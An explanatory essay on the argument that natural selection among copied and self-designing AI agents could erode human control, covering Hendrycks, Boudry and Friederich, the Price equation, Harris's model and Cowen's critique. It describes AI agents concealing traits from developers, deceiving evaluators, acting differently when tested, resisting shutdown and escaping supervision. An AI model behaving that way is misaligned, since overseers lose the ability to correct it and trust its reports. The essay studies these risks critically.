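# Natural selection, cheap copying and the loss of human control over AI

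## The argument and the ideas from evolution that it uses

Natural selection is the process by which some kinds in a population become common because they leave more descendants than others. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 for plants and animals, but the same logic can apply to things that are not alive, and some philosophers and AI researchers think it could come to apply to artificial intelligence. People run many versions of AI systems, keep some, drop others, and build the next ones from those they kept. The worry is that the versions best at getting copied would come to make up most of the systems running, whatever their makers intended, and that people would lose their work and eventually their control to these systems.

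Most of the discussion concerns AI agents, which are AI models set up to take actions over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run a copy. The prompts, memory, tools and code that turn the model into an agent are called its scaffold. People can copy and edit both the weights and the scaffold, and two agents with the same weights may behave quite differently if their scaffolds differ.

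The idea is much older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler got hold of Darwin's book shortly after moving to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about machines and evolution. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a kind of mechanical life that was still evolving. Butler expected machines to rule the world one day, and people to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) depicts a society that has destroyed most of its machines.

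### The argument in six steps

The fullest written version is by Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. People can copy an AI system cheaply, and a capable enough system might copy itself.
2. The copies vary.
3. Later versions inherit what earlier versions learned.
4. Some variants spread faster than others.
5. The traits that help a variant spread need not be the traits people want.
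6. So, over many rounds of copying, human control erodes.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims about how people build and use AI, and observation could show any of them to be false or only weakly true. Step 1 is the most likely to be true, since copying a file of weights costs almost nothing compared with training it, although every running copy still needs hardware. Copying by people is enough for step 1, so it does not require autonomous replication, in which a system replicates itself without human help or approval at each step.

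The differences in step 2 come from mutation, which here means any new difference, whether accidental, such as a random copying error in a self-copying program, or designed, such as a coding agent's rewrite of its own scaffold. AI differs most from animals in step 3. A dog's puppies don't inherit the skills it learned, but a copy of an AI system does, because those skills are stored in the system's weights or memory files. AI systems can also pick up traits from systems they do not descend from, which biologists call horizontal transmission. Step 4 is obviously true in a weak sense, because some products sell and others don't. People dispute how much of the difference comes from heritable traits of the AI and how much from price, marketing, or the company that owns it.

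Step 5 is partly theoretical. The theory of selection doesn't tie success at spreading to usefulness or honesty, so AI systems can spread without being useful or honest. Whether this happens, and to what extent, is again a question of fact. Step 6 is a prediction. It depends on the earlier steps being true and on the pressure they create being stronger than people's efforts to resist it.

### When natural selection occurs

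The theoretical link between steps 2 to 4 and a changing population comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

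While these conditions hold, the population will change. For AI, a variant's fitness is the rate at which people or machines copy it or keep it in use, relative to other variants.

The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Lewontin pointed out that they require no particular mechanism of inheritance and no struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. The conditions don't require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and one resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled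 every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Similarly, the ability to avoid shutdown should give an AI agent no advantage in a place where nobody shuts agents down.

Philosophers have since clarified the wording. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) noted that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height has no effect on reproduction after that. The paper also does not require variation to be random. That matters here because much of the change in AI is deliberate, and selection can act on an engineer's planned improvement as well as on an accident.

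The three conditions also don't specify who or what does the selecting, so the fact that AI meets them doesn't determine which traits will win. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* criticizes the argument on this point. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, and breeders have used it to produce many meek and obedient dogs, as well as fighting dogs when they wanted them. Which traits AI evolves therefore depends greatly on whether it evolves in a breeder setting, where people decide which systems get copied, or in an ecosystem setting, where AI systems copy themselves and no one chooses which survive. Boudry and Friederich call the first domestication and the second going feral.

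### The Price equation

To get from "the population will change" to an amount of change takes some arithmetic. The standard tool is an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $w$ is the fitness of one member of the population, here the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. $\bar{w}$ is the mean of $w$ over all members.
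- $z$ is the amount of some trait that a member has. $\bar{z}$ is the mean of $z$, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that mean from one generation to the next.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait, the average of $(w-\bar{w})(z-\bar{z})$. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies.
- $\Delta z$, without the bar, belongs to a single member. It is the average trait value among that member's descendants minus the member's own value.
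- $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ over the parent population, so members with many copies count for more.

The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. The last term covers everything else that can make descendants differ from their ancestors. For AI, that includes copying errors, retraining, redesign, and developers removing a trait they dislike.

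If an agent either has a trait or lacks it, $z$ can be 1 for agents that have it and 0 for agents that don't. The mean $\bar{z}$ is then the share of agents with the trait. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses this common method.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 agents carry a trait, such as a habit of flattering their users. Carriers have fitness 1.2 and the others 1.0, so the carriers leave 600 copies and the others 500. The carriers' share of the next generation is 600 out of 1,100, or 54.5%. In the equation, mean fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The last term is zero because every copy keeps its parent's trait. The change is therefore 0.05 divided by 1.1, or about 0.045, which matches the rise from 50% to 54.5%.

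Suppose developers notice the flattery and remove it from one in twelve of the copies that carry it. Fifty of the 600 lose the trait, which leaves 550 carriers among 1,100, or 50%. In the equation, $\Delta z$ is now −1/12 for every carrier, and the last term is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-1/12) = -0.05$. Selection adds 0.05 and correction subtracts 0.05, so the share of carriers does not change.

If developers keep correcting one in twelve of the copies that carry the trait, the share of carriers settles at a half from any starting point above zero, but it climbs again as soon as they stop. To eliminate the trait, they would have to remove it from more than one in six of the copies that carry it. They can only correct the carriers they can find. If some carriers hide the trait and their copies inherit the hiding, the hidden carriers keep their full advantage while the visible ones are corrected,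 so the correction selects for concealment.

Biologists are familiar with cases in which biased inheritance offsets selection. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes "a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay". Godfrey-Smith discusses an example, due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals who differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable, but offspring tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. All three conditions for natural selection hold, yet the population does not change because the bias in inheritance cancels the effect of selection. Routine correction by developers is a similar bias, which is a reason to doubt any argument that infers a takeover from the three conditions alone.

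Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have complained that the equation is a tautology people mistake for a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, but defends it as a useful way to separate selection from everything else. The argument about AI therefore needs measurements of the fitnesses and the rate of correction, which the equation doesn't supply. The equation alone also gives no reason to expect the selection term to be the larger one.

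### How fast selection could work

The Price equation describes change over one generation. Following a variant over more generations requires another assumption, and the simplest is that its advantage stays the same.

A variant that starts as 1 in 1,000 of a population and has a 2% advantage takes about 349 generations to reach half the population. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.02 each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 when $1.02^t = 999$, which gives $t = \ln 999 / \ln 1.02 \approx 349$. This takes just under a year at one generation a day, and about 8,700 years at 25 years a generation, which is roughly the human figure.

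The variant is rare for most of that time. It makes up only 5% of the population after 200 generations, then grows to 50% in the last 149. A developer who occasionally samples a few dozen agents could easily miss it until late in that period.

Fast turnover also leaves developers with more to correct at each check. If agents turn over daily and developers check them once a month, thirty generations pass between checks. In that time, a variant with a 2% advantage increases its ratio to the rest by about 80%. With the 20% advantage of the flattering agents, the ratio would grow more than two hundredfold.

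How much of this applies depends on what counts as a generation. Prompts, memory files and other parts of a scaffold can change within hours. New weights for a large model take far longer to produce. If a new set came every three months, the same rise to half the population would take 87 years. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime, but that is conjecture. The calculation also leaves out chance, which can wipe out a rare variant however good it is.

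Selection can favor a type just because it reproduces faster. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose individuals each split into two identical offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. Although individuals of both types leave the same number of offspring, the faster type doubles every day while the slower type grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day. An agent that is merely faster to set up and copy could crowd out a better one in the same way.

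### When AI systems design their successors

In the examples so far, the variants stay fixed while their shares change. The recent argument is often about AI systems that write the next AI systems. A successor might then have little in common with its parent, so the mathematics of small random mutations would not fit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) is the most developed attempt at a replacement.

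The argument starts from a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the trait $z$ in the Price equation is fitness and offspring are exactly like their parents, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness can never fall. This guarantee no longer holds when there is much mutation. If a type sits on a narrow peak of high fitness, most of its offspring mutate into bad designs, and a mediocre type whose mutants are also mediocre can outcompete it.

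Harris goes further from biology and models AI evolution as a branching tree that never returns to an earlier program. Each program has certain probabilities of designing various successors. People don't control these probabilities, but they do control fitness, meaning how much computing power each program's descendants get. Fitness need not rise in this model, because every program in a line may design a slightly worse successor, and the line's fitness can then sink towards zero. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, so a program that performs brilliantly but designs poor successors eventually disappears.

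With two added assumptions, mean fitness does approach the highest value that any reachable program can have (or come arbitrarily close to). Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve whatever fitness the population has reached, and the fittest of them outgrow everything else.

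The result most relevant to step 5 is about deception. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from fooling the people who evaluate it, and that programs inherit the two independently. Under the same assumptions as before, evolution then pushes both parts to their maximum. This can happen without an AI system escaping. A program in the model can propose a copy of itself as its successor, but people allocate all the computing power throughout. They still end up with the most deceptive programs available, because they unknowingly give more computing power to programs that deceive them.

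This result is a theorem about a model, and it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If evaluators caught deception often enough to cut off the programs that tried it, deception would lower fitness and selection would act against it. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any merging of code between lineages. Harris nevertheless concludes that, in practice, allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment should weaken the pressure to deceive people, though programs might still learn to game the tests.

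### Three routes to self-preservation

Much of the concern about evolving AI is that systems may resist being switched off. Such behaviour can arise in at least three ways, which people often confuse.

Suppose a company runs many AI agents and some are awkward to turn off, perhaps because daily operations have come to depend on them. When the company next makes cuts, it removes the agents that are easy to turn off and keeps the rest. If later versions derive from the survivors, agents become harder to turn off over time. This doesn't require any agent to have desires. Hendrycks compares such behaviour to that of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a grass blade, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no plan. It behaves this way because its ancestors left more descendants than flukes that did otherwise. Evolutionary writers call behaviour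 selfish if it increases a system's propagation at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If unfinished tasks score nothing and an interruption leaves a task unfinished, training may strengthen whatever the model does to avoid interruption. Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps what scores well, but it can work on a single model that has no descendants.

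An agent told to finish a company's accounts by Friday can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on Thursday. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents would seek them without having evolved to. Boudry and Friederich trace this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and set it aside as a separate argument. It requires an agent capable enough to see how these things help with its goal and to act on that, but it doesn't require a population or a history of copying.

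If a newly trained model resists shutdown in its first test, that is not evidence of selection among copies, because no copies have competed yet. Changing the training rewards addresses the problem that training caused, but does little about a market that keeps whichever agents are hardest to remove. Selection also doesn't necessarily protect the individual. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies but helps its relatives survive. Selection would likewise favor an agent that shut itself down to free hardware for two copies of itself.

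The routes can also combine. Training or reasoning could produce the first selfish agents, and selection would then only have to spread them. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so selection cannot have made it selfish. That is a fair point about where the trait comes from, but selection could still spread it. They reply, in effect, that to count as Darwinian, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

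## Hendrycks's 2023 argument that selection favours AIs over humans

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the 2023 paper for a wide audience. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, whatever their makers intend. In his slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) adds that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable", where misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

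Hendrycks considers it settled that AIs will undergo selection, because AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. In his view, the only open question is how intense the selection will be, which depends on how fast AIs change, how many different ones there are and how hard their owners compete. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who wrote the most detailed reply, agree that selection in this sense will occur but deny that it has to favour selfishness.

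### Many AIs, and what they inherit

Selection needs a population, so Hendrycks has to argue that there will be many AIs. He thinks abilities are more likely to spread gradually through many products than to appear overnight in one laboratory. Buyers also want different things, such as profit for a company, weapons for an army, or a suitable assistant for a private person. Even a single owner has a reason to keep a varied collection of models, because several together tend to make better predictions than one alone. Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story, which he finds highly improbable, about a laboratory called OpenMind that discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. OpenMind sells it at a reasonable price, which gives others little reason to build a rival, so its trustworthy researchers end up shaping nearly every AI in the world. The market has so far looked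 more like the varied one Hendrycks expects. In a February 2025 essay that puts his and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks in plain language, Boudry pointed to GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as competing variants.

Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, does not require anything like birth. In the simplest case, a developer adjusts an existing model. A model trained from scratch also inherits something, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked last time. AIs can also imitate earlier AIs. Ideas are passed on in the same way. Modern chemistry, for example, descends from alchemy.

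Counting loose forms of inheritance makes the condition easy to meet, but it also weakens what follows from it, because selection can build less on what it favoured in the previous round. Copying a model's file preserves everything about the model, including any tendency to deceive, while reusing a dataset may or may not pass that tendency on.

### What helps an AI spread

An AI can spread by being useful or by only seeming useful. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true, so when people are wrong, training rewards the falsehood they believe. Hendrycks expects this to produce models that tell users what they want to hear. An AI also spreads more easily if people find it hard to switch off. It could persuade its operators that an easy off-switch makes it unreliable, or become something they depend on for income or companionship. An AI that says "please don't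 turn me off!" may win protection from some people whether or not it feels anything. Power also helps an AI spread, because an agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep using it.

The most specific mechanism concerns what Hendrycks calls side-constraints, the rules that users attach to a goal. Suppose two companies tell their agents to maximize profit, but one adds "never break the law" and the other adds "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so if the two are equally able, it will earn at least as much, and more whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Buyers who copy the agent with the best results will then spread the weaker constraint, even if the agent rarely uses its extra freedom.

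The argument that weaker constraints give an agent an advantage holds if only results matter, but fails if other people respond to the constraints themselves. Suppliers might refuse to deal with an agent that cheats, or pay more to deal with one that can't. Fines might also exceed the profits from breaking rules. The advantage therefore depends on how often people catch agents that break rules and what they do to them.

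Hendrycks expects competition to make misbehaving AIs harder to catch. He predicts that companies will check an AI's work carefully at first, but that checking will seem wasteful after months or years without a correction. They will then give their AIs vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people. Companies that refuse will fall behind competitors that do this.

Hendrycks compares three generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that people will accept systems they understand less well in return for better performance,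 but not that the systems became more selfish. Competition is also only part of the explanation, since nobody knew how to write a general conversational program using the older, more transparent methods.

### People and AIs compared

Hendrycks argues that AIs will eventually be fitter than people in every respect, starting with speed. Microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second that passed. But this comparison overstates an AI's speed, because a large model carries out a huge number of operations for every word it writes. A model that takes ten seconds to write what takes a person three hours is about a thousand times faster, which is a large advantage but far less than a million.

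AIs could also learn more than people. One system could read every book on a subject in hours. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained in a 2024 lecture at Oxford that thousands of identical digital copies can each study different data and then share what they learn directly, according to Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. People have to teach each other slowly, and what a person hasn't passed on is lost when they die.

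The gap between AIs and humans is widest in copying. Humans need nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of care and schooling to produce an adult, who shares only half of each parent's genes. An AI can make a complete, fully developed copy of itself as soon as it has the hardware. Hendrycks adds that people can keep up only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AIs could maintain thousands or millions. AIs might therefore form groups too complex for people to join or understand.

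Most of this concerns ability, however, which differs from fitness. Boudry and Friederich mention that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle are numerous because people breed them, and their numbers have given them no control over anything. AIs could likewise become very numerous while people stayed in charge. Hendrycks connects ability to fitness through automation, treating each job that passes from a person to an AI as a sign that selection favours AIs. That is a reasonable measure of which workers employers prefer, but people would lose control only if they also handed over the decisions about which AIs to run.

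### Why AIs might not evolve kindness

Hendrycks argues that none of the mechanisms biologists use to explain the evolution of altruism would make AIs kind to people. Biologists use these mechanisms to explain why vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night, and why sterile ants work all their lives for their colony.

Reciprocity works when the other party can return the favour, either directly or through a good reputation. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than people to see us in the same way. This argument applies only once people have nothing useful to trade, and they have a great deal to offer while they own the data centres and the power supply.

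Kin selection favours help between relatives. According to a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the one who receives the help, and $r$ is how closely related they are. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI it is roughly zero, and no benefit would be large enough. (Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows.) Two exact copies of an AI would have an $r$ of 1 and should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kin selection among AIs would therefore make them loyal to one another.

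Selection between groups could have a similar effect. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but attack other troops without mercy. Hendrycks expects groups that mix humans and AIs to lose to all-AI groups if the all-AI groups work better.

The remaining hope is that very intelligent AIs would work out what is right and do it. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and that AIs will act on them. Hendrycks thinks each might be true but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three. An AI that concluded it should maximize the world's total pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might never lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing for their welfare.

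These arguments cover the ways kindness could arise without anybody choosing it. They leave out selection by people, who made dogs friendly by keeping the friendly ones.

### Similar arguments by Hinton and Bengio

Hinton made the case more briefly in the Oxford lecture. Gardels reports that Hinton predicted competing superintelligences would face survival of the fittest, with the advantage going to whichever could grab the most resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), an account of the same event, Hinton said that digital intelligence does not evolve, which should make it less susceptible to religion and wars. The two remarks are consistent if today's AIs did not evolve but could start to evolve by competing.

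By 2026 Hinton was applying the idea to AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in New York in which Hinton traced human tribalism to competition between warring bands of chimps. Hinton then said that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would produce things that "aren't nice beings towards us". The companies choose what to build, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, so his claim is open to the objection that Boudry and Friederich raise against Hendrycks.

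In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that people could lose control of powerful AI systems that act in the world with nobody checking their actions. Hendrycks expects competition to lead companies into that situation.

### The objection from dog breeding

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, using the term for any process in which heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing among them. The conclusion depends on this blind selection, while the premises establish only selection in general.

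Dog breeding shows that intense selection can produce the opposite of selfishness. People made many dogs meek by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could select AIs for killing. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates.

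On this view, AI systems are still fully domesticated. GPT-5 succeeded GPT-4 because people decided to train and release it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. People mostly want AIs that do as they are told. In a plain-language essay on his and Friederich's reply, Boudry notes that companies scramble to update chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave a spouse, and that some chatbots have become so careful that users find them boring. He also admits that breeding often changes animals only superficially. Dogs still bite, and cattle still fight to stay alive after thousands of years of domestication.

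Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix to the paper. People who choose between AIs are often under too much pressure to choose freely. If a company picks whichever AI keeps it competitive, calling this artificial selection isn't very informative, and Hendrycks would say that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A developer who selects for unselfish AIs may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Once people depend on an AI, it may be too late to select against it.

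This is a good answer to anyone who thinks breeders always get what they want, but it doesn't show that the most competitive AI will be selfish. Dairy farmers face fierce competition and have little freedom in what they breed for, yet the pressure on them is to breed cows that give a lot of milk and are easy to handle.

A company has a strong reason to get rid of a selfish AI that cheats the company, but much less reason to get rid of one that cheats the public on the company's behalf. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for weak side-constraints, where the user gains and other people are harmed, and weakest for AIs that turn against their own users.

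### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to explain why selection can occur without producing the usual results. Each dimension of this space measures one way that an evolving population can resemble or differ from the textbook cases. In those cases, copying is faithful but imperfect, changes are small, traits come only from parents, and success depends on the individual's own features. Cases further from these include most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate, and empires, which grow and shrink without having anything that counts as offspring.

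AI development differs from textbook cases of natural selection in several ways. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, so variation is directed. They can also redesign a system from scratch, making large changes in one step. Companies borrow from each other, and this horizontal transmission mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as a result. People also guide the selection as well as the variation, and Boudry and Friederich think this affects the outcome most.

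The points about variation and inheritance are less reassuring than the one about who selects. Large leaps could discard a selfish tendency before it built up, but a redesign might also introduce one all at once. Horizontal transmission makes it harder for a whole lineage to win, but it can help a single trait spread. Antibiotic resistance, for example, spreads faster because unrelated bacteria swap genes. Similarly, a trick that wins customers for one company's agent could soon turn up in its rivals' agents.

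Boudry and Friederich also object that Hendrycks never says where AI mutations will come from. The mutations might be copying errors or deliberate changes, small or large. Since digital copying is almost free of errors, most variation will probably come from people, training, and AIs that edit themselves or each other. Human foresight offers less protection as more of this variation comes from AIs.

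### Aviation and nuclear power

Even if people do the selecting, competition with each other might lead them to breed dangerous AIs unintentionally. Boudry and Friederich respond that dangerous technology became safer under competition in two industries, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive safely, and they investigate every accident thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even after counting accidents and waste, although critics predicted that competition between operators would erode safety standards.

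These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Regulators, courts and frightened customers prevented this by making unsafe products expensive for the companies that sold them, and Boudry's essay gives public fear of radiation as a main reason for nuclear power's record. A plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI that misleads regulators for its owner's benefit may harm people who never bought it and never find out.

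Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences themselves. The first is that AI has so many uses that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail, whereas nuclear regulators can concentrate on known dangers such as a loss of coolant. They reply that these many uses also bring many different tests and rules, none of which favours selfishness. The second is that even the makers of AI systems don't fully understand how they work. But breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history and still shaped their animals. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. However, testing a potato doesn't change how poisonous it is, while an AI might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

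Rivalry between countries poses a separate problem, because governments at war care less about safety than airline passengers do. Boudry argues that even hostile governments have no use for AIs that might turn on them. Hendrycks describes a case where they might take the risk. A government is certain it will lose a war unless it gives its weapons more autonomy, but it thinks there is a 10% chance that doing so would make it lose control of them. Many governments would accept that risk. This explains how competition could lead people to knowingly build dangerous weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons would evolve to be selfish.

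### Can selection produce deception?

If people select for docile AIs, a selfish AI that understands the test could pretend to be docile. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests, so regulators were rewarding cars for passing the test rather than for being clean. Similarly, societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people often behave well when they might get caught.

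Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular because such an AI would already have to be selfish. But training or an AI's own reasoning could produce the first selfish AIs. The harder question is whether selection would then make them more common.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 agents are selfish and that 10 of those hide it. Each round, developers find and remove half of the visibly selfish agents. After four rounds, about 6 of the 90 visibly selfish agents are left, along with all 10 of the hidden ones. This screening increases the hidden agents' share of the selfish agents from 10% to 64%, but there are still only 10 of them, and their share of the whole population goes up only from 1% to 1.1%.

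The hidden agents can take over only if they do better than the honest ones, which also pass every test. Hiding alone doesn't give them that advantage, so they must also gain something by acting selfishly when unobserved, such as profits from breaking rules. The argument from deception therefore depends on the argument about weak side-constraints. If cheating brings no advantage, concealment only allows a few cheats to survive.

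Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe without first becoming gradually more selfish, and that people would then take little comfort from knowing natural selection was not to blame.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen, in his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many that could apply. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

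Cowen wanted any model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted it to include the principal-agent contracts people can use, such as payment by results, which give an agent a reason to work well when its employer can't watch everything it does. In theory, a well-designed contract can get an agent that doesn't mind risk to work as well as if the employer were watching. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, but will still do a fair amount of work under many conditions. If AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

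A very simple model shows what is at stake. Call an agent with weak side-constraints lax and one with strong ones strict. Let strict agents have a fitness of 1. Lax agents gain $g$ from breaking rules and lose $d$ because some customers avoid them, and in each generation developers catch a fraction $p$ of them and delete them before they leave any copies. The fitness of lax agents is then

$$(1-p)(1+g-d)$$

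and they spread whenever this is greater than 1. If rule-breaking adds 10% and customers' distaste takes away 4%, lax agents spread unless developers catch at least 5.7% of them in every generation. If distaste takes away 10% or more, they never spread. Hendrycks in effect expects $g$ to be large and $p$ to fall as AIs become cleverer. Cowen is pointing to $d$, and Boudry and Friederich to both $d$ and $p$. The 2023 exchange contained no measurements of any of the three, which is a good reason to distrust a figure like 80%.

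Cowen's suggestions also have weaknesses. An AI that people copy because it pleases them may be flattering them, as Hendrycks had already argued. A contract that pays by results works only if the employer can tell what the results are and has something the agent wants. Harris's 2026 model of self-designing programs includes part of what Cowen asked for, since people decide which programs get computing power. But the model has no contracts, and its evaluators cannot punish deception they discover.

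### AIs that copy themselves without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that we should expect selfish AIs in one situation, where AIs copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Such AIs might well resist attempts to switch them off or reprogram them. As an example, Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined the military breeding the perfect soldier by having millions of robots fight in a walled jungle for control of a factory, which the winners use to make more robots. A reckless person might set up something like this deliberately, or AIs might escape human control by accident.

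Writing their reply changed both Boudry's and Friederich's views. In an essay about the reply, Boudry reports now taking evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about them but still worries about other kinds of AI disaster.

Boudry and Friederich do not think that an AI's escape from human control would necessarily lead to blind selection. A very intelligent AI could design its own successors, so it would have little reason to leave its future to clumsy trial and error. They even expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases, just as it already matters less for the plants and animals that people breed.

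This is right about a single AI planning its own future, but selection will still operate between several AIs, even if each plans with great foresight. Hendrycks suggests that AIs able to edit their own values might keep some that don't help them spread, and would then lose to AIs that valued spreading above everything else. He calls this "fitness convergence". It is conjecture, and it assumes that competition is severe enough for any distraction from spreading to put an AI at a serious disadvantage.

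### A single AI, or a single authority

The competition would end if somebody won it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of powers, or a superintelligent machine.

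Bostrom was mainly concerned with digital copies of human minds. Those that handed over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules might outcompete the rest, until nothing conscious was left. People could stop such a process either by preventing the harmful variants from arising or by changing the conditions so that they no longer have an advantage, for instance by taxing them.

Preventing variation works well against random errors, since encryption could ensure that almost any accidental change made a copy unusable. But prevention does little about changes that come from learning or from new combinations of parts, and it comes too late if some harmful variants already exist. Changing the conditions of selection is more promising, but one country can't do it alone. A country that taxed its most productive AIs would fall behind one that didn't, and selection would continue between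 the countries.

This supports Hendrycks's pessimism about individual companies and governments, but it also suggests a way out. If one AI or one authority gained lasting control, the argument from selection would no longer apply at the top level. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection, but doubts that one AI will pull so far ahead of the others. A single dominant AI would not automatically end selection either, because copies of it that learned separately would come to differ, and some might then spread at the expense of others. To prevent this, it would have to keep merging what its copies learned, or police them. Ending selection also would not guarantee that people fare well, since Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a world dictatorship.

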